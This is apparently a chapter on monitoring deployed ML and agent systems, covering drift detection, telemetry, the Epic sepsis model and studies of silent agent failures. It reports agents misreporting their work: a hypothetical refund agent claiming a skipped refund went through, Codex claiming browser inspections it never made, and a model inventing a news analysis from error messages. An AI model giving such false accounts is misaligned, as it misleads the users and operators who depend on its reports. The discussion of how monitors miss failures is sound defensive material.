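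Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a pedestrian must never be labeled "statue". The rule works in a simulator, where each object's true identity is known, but a car on the road would need a substitute for that knowledge, such as a second kind of sensor. They acknowledge that the monitor is only as good as its rules and that they tested one type of rule on one network in simulation. They measured detection, but not whether a fallback would have prevented a collision.

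### Inputs unlike the training data

For many components, nobody can write a suitable rule. For example, no formula over pixels defines a healthy lung. Operators can instead look for statistical signs that the component is working outside its training conditions. *Out-of-distribution detection* scores how different each input seems from the training data. Common scores use the classifier's highest softmax value or the distance between the input's activations and those of the training examples.

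Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score measures unfamiliarity. A low softmax value means that the classifier has spread its probability over several labels. This also happens with familiar photographs that contain several objects, so a detector may flag them needlessly. An unfamiliar image can also get a high softmax value. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors using scores based on the outputs of 14 image classifiers also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

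Distance scores have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a distance score to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, close to guessing, because the classifier's training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats.

The usual remedies only partly help. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice. Training a classifier to be uncertain about a wide set of unfamiliar images, much as Hein and colleagues did with noise, improved detection on most of the tests. But it cut accuracy by more than 10% on images that looked different but kept the same correct label. A hospital that buys a new scanner usually wants the classifier to keep working on such images.

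### Tests for drift

A *drift test* compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch and estimates how likely such a difference would be if nothing had changed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many versions of this test on two sets of small images. The version that performed best overall ran each image through the classifier and compared the distributions of the resulting softmax values. The table shows how often this version detected three of the changes tested.

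| Change | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Images of one class removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Weak noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |

Larger batches make detection more likely but delay it. A clinic that takes 50 scans a day needs 20 days to collect 1,000. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also found better detection with larger batches of satellite images, but the improvement varied widely between models and methods.

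The tests also detected changes that did no harm. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The classifier still performed well despite this difference.

Some alarms occur even when nothing has changed. If a monitor tests 14 independent features each day and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, at least one will give a false alarm on 51% of days (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift. One detector was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up

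(new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share)

over the bins, with an alarm usually set at 0.2. With ten equal bins and a batch of 50, each bin should hold five cases. Chance can easily put two cases in one bin and nine in another, and two bins of each kind are enough to exceed 0.2. The PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 29 days with batches of 100 and on fewer than two with batches of 200.

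Singh found that another detector, MMD, rarely gave false alarms but missed nearly all the drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did best overall, with false alarms on fewer than one day in 30. That figure is suspiciously low, since even one test a day at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days.

### Harmful and harmless changes

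Operators mostly want to know whether a change has made the model less accurate. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on *prior-fitted networks*, which read labelled rows and predict the labels of new ones without further training. They tested 14 changes, including different hospitals, image styles and groups of people, and called a change harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table averages the results over the seven harmful and the seven harmless changes.

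| Detector | Alarms on harmful changes | Alarms on harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Highest softmax value | 95% | 55% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| CALD, on the model TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD, on the model TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

Nguyen and colleagues propose CALD, which briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a small labelled set. On familiar data these aims conflict, so the error on the labelled set stays high. An unusually low error therefore triggers an alarm. If nothing has changed, the false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen level and K is the number of calibration runs. With α at 5% and 50 runs, the limit is about 7%.

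This guarantee doesn't cover the results in the table, because the researchers chose a setting for each dataset using data they knew had changed. They report that a fixed setting performed similarly on average. CALD's advantage over the simple softmax score is modest and appeared with only one of the two models.

In one harmless case, a change in census data made the income predictions 9.4 points more accurate, but 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm almost every time. Nguyen and colleagues explain that detectors of this kind can't avoid such mistakes because they have no labels to show where the model is wrong. If the right answer for each input stays the same, accuracy changes only when more or fewer inputs fall where the model is wrong. For example, if an income model is wrong only about self-employed people, an influx of students makes the data look very different but lowers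 the error rate.

The opposite problem arises when the right answers change but the inputs don't. In a recession, people with the same incomes and debts as before may default more often. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) simulated this with 1.37 million loans by altering the outcomes but not the applications. All four monitors showed a change of exactly zero because they used only the applications and the model's outputs, neither of which had changed.

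*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without an assumption linking old data to new, you can't learn how the labels have changed by collecting more unlabelled inputs. Lenders have to wait for the outcomes, which take 12 to 36 months in consumer credit, according to Solozobov.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy directly. *Importance weighting* does this by giving more weight to labelled reference cases of the kinds that have become more common. Suppose a model is right for 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. If 80% of the reference patients are younger, its accuracy on the reference data is 90%. If only half of the new patients are younger, its estimated accuracy for them is 82.5%.

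Another method estimates accuracy by averaging the model's confidence over the new cases. Since raw confidence is usually too high, developers first rescale it until the average matches the known accuracy on labelled data. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) shows that using one correction for all labels works badly when some are rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common labels and underconfident about rare ones. Overall accuracy can also mislead, since a model that calls every patient healthy is 95% accurate if 5% of them are ill.

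The MOVAL tool corrects each label separately, combines several confidence scores and also estimates measures such as the share of ill patients the model finds. Across 6,572 test settings, mostly involving images affected by changes in how they were taken, it reduced estimation error compared with earlier methods by 43% on real-world classification and over 50% on outlining structures in images.

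*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays fixed. So they would miss the effect of the recession. Confidence-based estimates also fail when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, as in the earlier example of the scan from a new type of machine.

A few real labels can correct this. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having an expert label the inputs that look least like the reference data, then checking the model's accuracy on those. They could approximate the model's accuracy on the new data by labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs.

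### A sepsis model in use

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how long a deployed component can perform poorly before anyone measures it. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score for each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. Epic had reported better results because it defined sepsis differently, using billing codes to identify cases, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than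 claimed*.

Part of the model's accuracy may also have come from tests and treatment already started by the doctors it was supposed to warn. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. A drift test would probably not have exposed any of this, because it detects changes and the model could have been this weak from its first day.

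Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients it flagged had or developed sepsis.

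The model gives no reliable score in the first hour if a blood count is missing, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the threshold would catch only about 42% of all cases there. The threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, and Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model locally. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the model's first version.

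### Why most alerts can be false

A monitor's precision falls as failures become rarer, as in the earlier example where it dropped from 67% to 16%. If π is the share of outputs that are wrong, r the monitor's recall and f its false alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. Among 10,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, or about 15%, are for wrong outputs.

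The sepsis study shows the same effect. The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where it had an AUROC of 0.92 and raised false alarms for 4% of patients without sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUROC was 0.85 and the false alarm rate was 12%. But 20% of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was less common among its patients in the study (1.8% versus 6.4%).

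FAME's lack of false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios is also less reassuring when failures are rare. If the network failed in 1% of drives and the monitor's false alarm rate were at the upper bound of 3.6%, about four in five alerts would be false. Yang and Wang would need roughly 400 ordinary scenarios without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that at least half of the alerts would be right.

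Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alert can increase precision. If each has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, and they err independently, their joint alerts catch 81% of failures with a false alarm rate of 0.25%. At a 1% failure rate, 77% of those alerts are correct. Real monitors seldom err independently, though. Two detectors that use the same classifier's softmax values will tend to raise the same false alarms and miss the same high-confidence errors.

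Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on how the person or system receiving the alert responds. If a radiologist rechecks each flagged scan, the hospital finds one error for every six or seven scans rechecked, which may be well worth the time. If each alert stops a car on a motorway, the car makes more than five needless emergency stops for each justified one. To reduce needless stops, engineers can raise the alarm threshold, which lets more failures through, or have the car slow down first.

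## What telemetry records and who notices

A runtime monitor catches only the failures that break one of its rules. To find the others, somebody has to examine the system's *telemetry*, the record it produces about itself as it runs. Telemetry includes logs (timestamped messages), traces (the steps of one request, in order), metrics (numbers such as requests per minute) and alerts.

Operators commonly watch latency (the time a request takes), the error rate and status codes. For example, two customers might ask an airline's agent for a refund. The agent looks up both bookings, issues the first refund, skips the second and tells both customers that the money is on its way. The run without the refund takes nine seconds instead of ten, and every call returns status code 200. Latency depends on how much text the model reads and writes, not on whether the text is true. Status codes cover only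 the requests the agent sent, so the missing refund request has none. If refund calls sometimes fail, the error rate can fall when the agent stops making them.

To tell the two runs apart, an operator needs a fuller record.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The input to each model call | An error message or outdated text where data should be |
| All retrieved sources, cited or not | A document that contradicts the answer |
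| Tool requests and results | An ignored filter, or an action the agent only claimed to take |
| The end state of the environment | A refund that never reached the payment system |
| Retries and their causes | A recurring fault that later attempts hide, or a repeated payment |
| Abstentions | A model update after which the system answers questions it used to decline |
| The reason for stopping | A run that hit its step limit or gave up |

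The end state has to come from the payment records, not from the agent or its harness.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, so that programs from different makers produce comparable records. Its conventions for generative AI, which give standard names to facts about model calls and agent runs, are still unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) says the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reports that everything in that repository still had the status "Development" on 4 December, so the names can change.

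A trace consists of *spans*, each covering one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a typical trace, in which one span for the whole agent run contains a span for each model call and tool call. The spans record durations, the model's name, the number of tokens and a "finish reason".

These fields show little about whether the answer is right. The finish reason records why the model stopped generating text in one call, and it can be "stop" whether the agent completed the task, abstained or gave up. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires an error type only if the operation ended in an error, so a fluent but false answer has no error type.

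By default, the telemetry also leaves out prompts, answers, tool arguments and tool results. Holloran gives good reasons for this: prompts contain personal data, they can exceed the size limits of telemetry services, and those services may have looser access controls than the company's own database. But the default omits the evidence needed for most rows of the table above. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* partly solves this with an optional record that stores inputs, outputs and tool results separately from the trace, so an operator can restrict access to this content without hiding the trace.

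The same page defines a record for evaluation results, with a score, a label such as "pass" or "incorrect", and an explanation. Developers could use it to attach the result of a count check or a human review to the answer that was checked. The convention standardises only how the result is recorded, so somebody still has to supply a reliable evaluator. The standard fields for a model call don't cover abstentions or the number of retries.

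Under the conventions, one span should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries. Holloran warns that if a developer measures only the last attempt, a refused request followed by a success looks like one fast call. A correct span includes the time lost to failed attempts, but the developer has to add a field to show how many there were.

Many operators save only some of their traces to limit costs. An operator who saves every trace with an error and 5% of the rest keeps all the signalled failures but loses about 95% of the silent ones.

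Telemetry itself can also be silently wrong. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text that the provider has stored from earlier requests, while Anthropic's excludes it. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them stored, a program that copies these counts would record 10,000 for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which agents write the recording code, a tool called Weaver checks the resulting telemetry, and engineers review the work. The engineers' review still matters because a check of names and formats would accept both token counts.

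### Twenty-two incidents in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies how long failures went unnoticed in a personal-assistant agent that has run on one Mac since March 2026. The agent performs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses models from eight providers and sends messages to its owner over WhatsApp and Discord. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 automated tests and a daily audit of 827 further checks.

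Between 9 April and 2 June, 22 incidents met Wu's conditions. Each affected the live system, looked normal on all automated indicators for a period, and ended with a full written analysis. Wu sorted them by mechanism.

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | Code worked on the Linux development machine but not on the Mac |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
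| Lost or diluted errors | 5 | A summary counted failed checks but not crashed ones, and reported that everything was in order |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Missed steps and faulty diagnosis | 8 | A finished, tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu reports that the silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved a note about a finished task in a file that the surrounding software reserved for a control function. When that file contained text, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed code if nothing needed attention, then deleted the code before sending the reply. The owner saw no replies to their messages, even though every component worked as designed.

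In the 60-day case, a backup was failing because macOS did not allow scheduled programs to use the external disk. macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the refusals in the operating system's own log. A record has to distinguish "found nothing" from "was not allowed to look" to prevent such mistakes.

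Wu found that failures went unnoticed for longer when the fault was further from anything that observed it, and that this distance mattered more than the complexity of the code. Faults in installation, system permissions and the monitoring itself went unnoticed longest.

A person reading the delivered messages found about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Automated tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught in time never became a silent incident. The owner began spending 30 minutes a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, and this continued to find more failures than the automated checks did. A language model that reviewed the previous day's output found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also wrongly reported that a text was cut off. This mixed record is consistent with the poor performance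 of LLM judges at detecting false success in customer service.

### How an error message became a news report

In the four fabrication cases, the system turned an internal error into fluent, fitting but false output, which Wu calls *fail-plausible* behaviour. In a gray failure, monitoring misses a problem that users can notice, but a fail-plausible failure looks like a normal result to users as well.

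The clearest case began in a nightly job that looks for patterns across about 290 notes. The job first uses a model to extract points of interest from the notes, then makes another model call to find connections between them.

1. A malformed character in text from a website made the program break off while writing a request to the model.
2. The software that passes on such requests rejected the incomplete one with error code 400.
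3. The program wrote the error message to its normal output channel, from which the next step read its data, instead of to the separate channel for errors.
4. The store of extracted points filled with lines about an HTTP error and bad JSON, the data format of the request.
5. The second model call, with instructions to find connections, produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models, and the crisis was invented.
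6. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

Wu divides the causes of such incidents into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the problem and a concealer that hides it. Here the malformed character was the trigger. Removing it alone would have left the system open to any other error that produced a message. The most important repair therefore addressed the amplifier, with a three-character code change that sent error messages to their own channel.

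In an OpenTelemetry trace with default settings, the rejected request would appear as an error, but the call that wrote the digest would look normal because the trace would omit its input. If the trace included that input, anyone who opened the call would see error messages in place of the notes.

Two other cases also began with misplaced text. In one, the system stored an alert in the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question with invented instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. In the other, a digest included a list of research papers relevant to the owner's project, and the model falsely announced that the project had been publicly released.

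Wu describes fail-plausible errors as specific to systems that generate language, but the fourth case doesn't quite fit. When the model call in a weekly review failed, ordinary code assembled leftover headings into something that looked like a review and recorded that the model had worked. Conventional software can therefore fail this way too if somebody has written code to fill in missing content, though a language model can fill it in without such code.

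### Preventing an incident and preventing its repetition

Wu then tested the daily audit against the first 15 incidents. As it stood before each incident, the audit could not have fully prevented any of them and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the problem belonged to a category that no check covered. The guards added afterwards were given at least half marks, in 13 of the 15 cases, for blocking the same kind of failure in future.

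Wu concludes that audits prevent repetition but do not predict new problems. The audit's score of 0 out of 15 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study includes only failures that got past the audit. The score would be the same if the audit had prevented 50 other incidents. The evidence that audits prevent repetition is Wu's judgement of what the guards would block, not a count of repeated failures that they stopped.

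Developers added a missing line of code to one script, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight other scripts. By contrast, Wu recorded no recurrence of any problem for which the developers had written an automatic scan of the whole codebase, though the study covered only a few weeks.

The study is also limited to one system on one operating system. The owner and an AI assistant, Claude, classified the incidents without independent coders, and Claude had also helped build the system, write the incident analyses and draft the paper. The study omits failures that nobody had noticed by its end, so the longest silent failures may have lasted more than 60 days. The 70% figure also depends on an attentive owner who reads the messages. In a company whose agent holds a million conversations a day, people can read only a tiny share of them.

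### Recognising silent errors in other agents

A test with known answers can also count failures that a user might overlook. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran *multi-agent systems*, in which several agents divide up a task, and recorded the runs with software based on OpenTelemetry. The table shows the kinds of failure it found.

| Kind of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Missing detail or incomplete answer | 47.6% |
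| Wrong fact or name | 27.7% |
| Empty answer | 16.0% |
| Exception | 6.4% |
| Timeout | 1.9% |
| Other | 0.5% |

Ma and colleagues classify the first two kinds, about 75% of failures, as silent. Exceptions and timeouts together account for 8%, so an alert based on those two signals would miss about nine failures in ten. A simple check for empty answers would find another 16%. These percentages are of failures, not of all runs. Most of the models were small and are now old.

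The classification is also uncertain, because a language model assigned the failure types and three other models often disagreed about them. Judging some runs requires the execution trace as well as the answer. In one example, the agents repeatedly produced the right answer but never finished because they were stuck in a loop of reviews, so a judge that saw only the answer could count the run as a success.

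Traces also showed how much normal runs vary. On average, two runs of the same system shared 86% of the connections between agents, but the order of the calls was only 65% similar. Operators of conventional services often treat an unusual pattern of calls as a warning, but for agents, an alarm based on call order could go off during many successful runs. Ma and colleagues add that current tools mostly omit details that would explain a failure, such as the number and causes of retries, why an agent failed and the quality of its output.

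Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked at failures that users had noticed. They read 3,037 widely discussed bug reports from the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI and the agent-building frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. In 255 of them, the bug appeared only when the model gave a particular kind of response and the harness handled it badly. Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 reports, ahead of crashes with 71.

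The harness strongly affected how visible a bug was. Silent errors made up 68% of the Codex reports but only 11% of the LangChain reports, where 79% were crashes. One reason is that LangChain often raised an exception when a model's reply did not match the expected format.

In one silent error, Codex wrote that it had started a web application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of such calls. In another, the harness shortened a long conversation and left out the agent's earlier edits, so the agent started planning the work again and waited for the user. A user can't recognise either error from the final message alone, and has to compare the first message with the tool log and the second with the changed files and the earlier conversation.

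| Study | What it counted | Silent share | Main evidence of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | 22 incidents with a silent period | 100%, by selection | A person reading the delivered output |
| Ma and colleagues | Failures in test runs | 75% | A reference answer |
| Chen and colleagues | 255 user bug reports | 42% | Tool logs, changed files or the full history |

The shares differ partly because the studies collected failures differently. As with the bug reports on distributed systems, 42% probably understates the true share of silent failures. None of the figures measures how often agents fail silently in everyday use.

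Chen and colleagues recommend automated checks that compare an agent's claims with the record of its actions. If an agent claims to have run the tests, software can search the log for that call and its result. Such a check would catch the invented browser inspection, but not an agent that ran the wrong test and truthfully reported that it had passed.

### Testing the record and its guards

An operator can evaluate telemetry by planting faults in a copy of the system and observing who or what detects them. A fault might replace a tool's result with a plausible wrong number, remove a scheduled job, or put an error message in the model's input. The people who normally watch the system should not know when the faults occur, because if they knew, they would read the output more carefully than usual.

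| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Planted faults detected, divided by all planted faults | Planting only faults that the guards were built to catch |
| Time to detection | Time from the first wrong output until a person knows that something is wrong | Leaving out faults that nobody detected |
| False alarms | Alerts in runs without a fault, divided by all such runs | Ignoring how rare real failures are, which determines how many alerts are false |
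| Traceability | Share of detected faults whose first wrong step an engineer can find from the record | Using an engineer who already knows the fault |

Suppose a tester plants ten faults. People find six of them after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 hours, and nobody finds the other four within a week. The average detection time is 3.3 hours, but that leaves out the four faults nobody found. For all ten, the median is 6.5 hours and the 90th percentile is more than a week. Wu proposes reporting such percentiles for agent systems because, in the incidents studied, detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair.

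Wu's system also provides an example of poor traceability. An evening digest failed on two days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The cause was that daytime jobs had used up the free quota of a backup provider. The provider's reply included this, but three programs in a row passed on only part of the reply. Under a traceability test, this fault would count as detected but not traced.

For agents, the record should include the model's exact response, because the model may not produce it again. Developers can then replay that response to the harness and test whether a repair works. Without this record, developers will find it hard to decide what to repair. In 116 of the 255 bug reports that Chen and colleagues studied, developers took part in the discussion but didn't settle whether to change the model or the harness.

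Each guard also needs its own test. In what Wu calls *sabotage validation*, a developer deliberately creates the problem that a guard should catch, confirms that the guard reacts, and then undoes the change. In one such test, a new guard failed to react. The audit software read each check's code from one field of a file, but 67 of the 827 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For those checks, the software ran an empty program, which always succeeds, so it had reported 67 passes every time for months.

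Sabotage also exposed guards that searched the code for a piece of text and found it in their own source. But a guard that passes the test may still cover too little. Wu's team staged 16 destructive scenarios, ten from past incidents and six aimed at suspected weaknesses. The system handled all 16 only after the developers added guards in response to the first attempt. The final score therefore shows that the repairs worked, but it doesn't measure how the system would handle new scenarios.

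A sabotage test should continue until a person receives a usable message. During the nine-hour outage, three alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours blocked the messages, including those on the emergency channel. Another program wrote a warning to a log but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the service worked. A tester who only checked the log for a warning would have concluded that the second alarm worked.

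### Estimating what nobody found

Planted faults show how well a system detects known problems, but operators also want to know how many real failures they have missed. One method is to check a random sample of outputs against ground truth. Suppose an auditor checks 300 outputs and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

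p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

If an auditor checks 300 outputs and finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of outputs checked. A system that produces a million outputs a month could still have almost 10,000 wrong ones. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 outputs without finding a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

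The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If auditors recognise only 70% of the failures they review, the limit rises from 1% to 1.4%. The sample must also be random and cover the whole period, because 300 good outputs from Monday can't rule out a fault that began on Tuesday. An audit of delivered outputs can't find a digest that was never produced because its job didn't run, so the auditor should also sample from the list of outputs that the system was supposed to deliver.

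*Capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals, estimates the number of missed failures from the overlap between two detectors. Suppose a rule-based monitor and a human reviewer examine the same month of output. The monitor finds 40 failures and the reviewer finds 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The reviewer has found 12 of the monitor's 40, or 30%. If the two detect failures independently, the reviewer should also have found about 30% of all failures, which gives a total of

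40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 distinct failures out of an estimated 100, so about 42 remain undetected. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small, and the 95% range for the total is about 65 to 130. Somebody must first confirm every failure on the lists, because false alarms inflate the estimate. If each list also contained ten false alarms that the other did not, the same formula would give a total of 167.

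The larger risk is that both detectors miss the same kinds of failure, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 200 failures, and 100 of them are fluent answers with a wrong fact that neither the monitor nor the reviewer can recognise. The two would still find 40 and 30 of the other 100, with 12 in common, and the formula would still give 100. The estimate can also be too high if the detectors tend to catch different kinds of failure. With an overlap of only four, it would be 300, even if few failures had escaped both.

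A tester can expose some of the blind spots the detectors share by planting a known number of faults. If the tester adds 20 fluent answers with wrong facts and neither detector finds any, the estimate of 100 probably leaves out most real failures of that kind. To count them, the operator needs a third method that doesn't depend on how an answer reads, such as comparing a random sample of answers with the original records.
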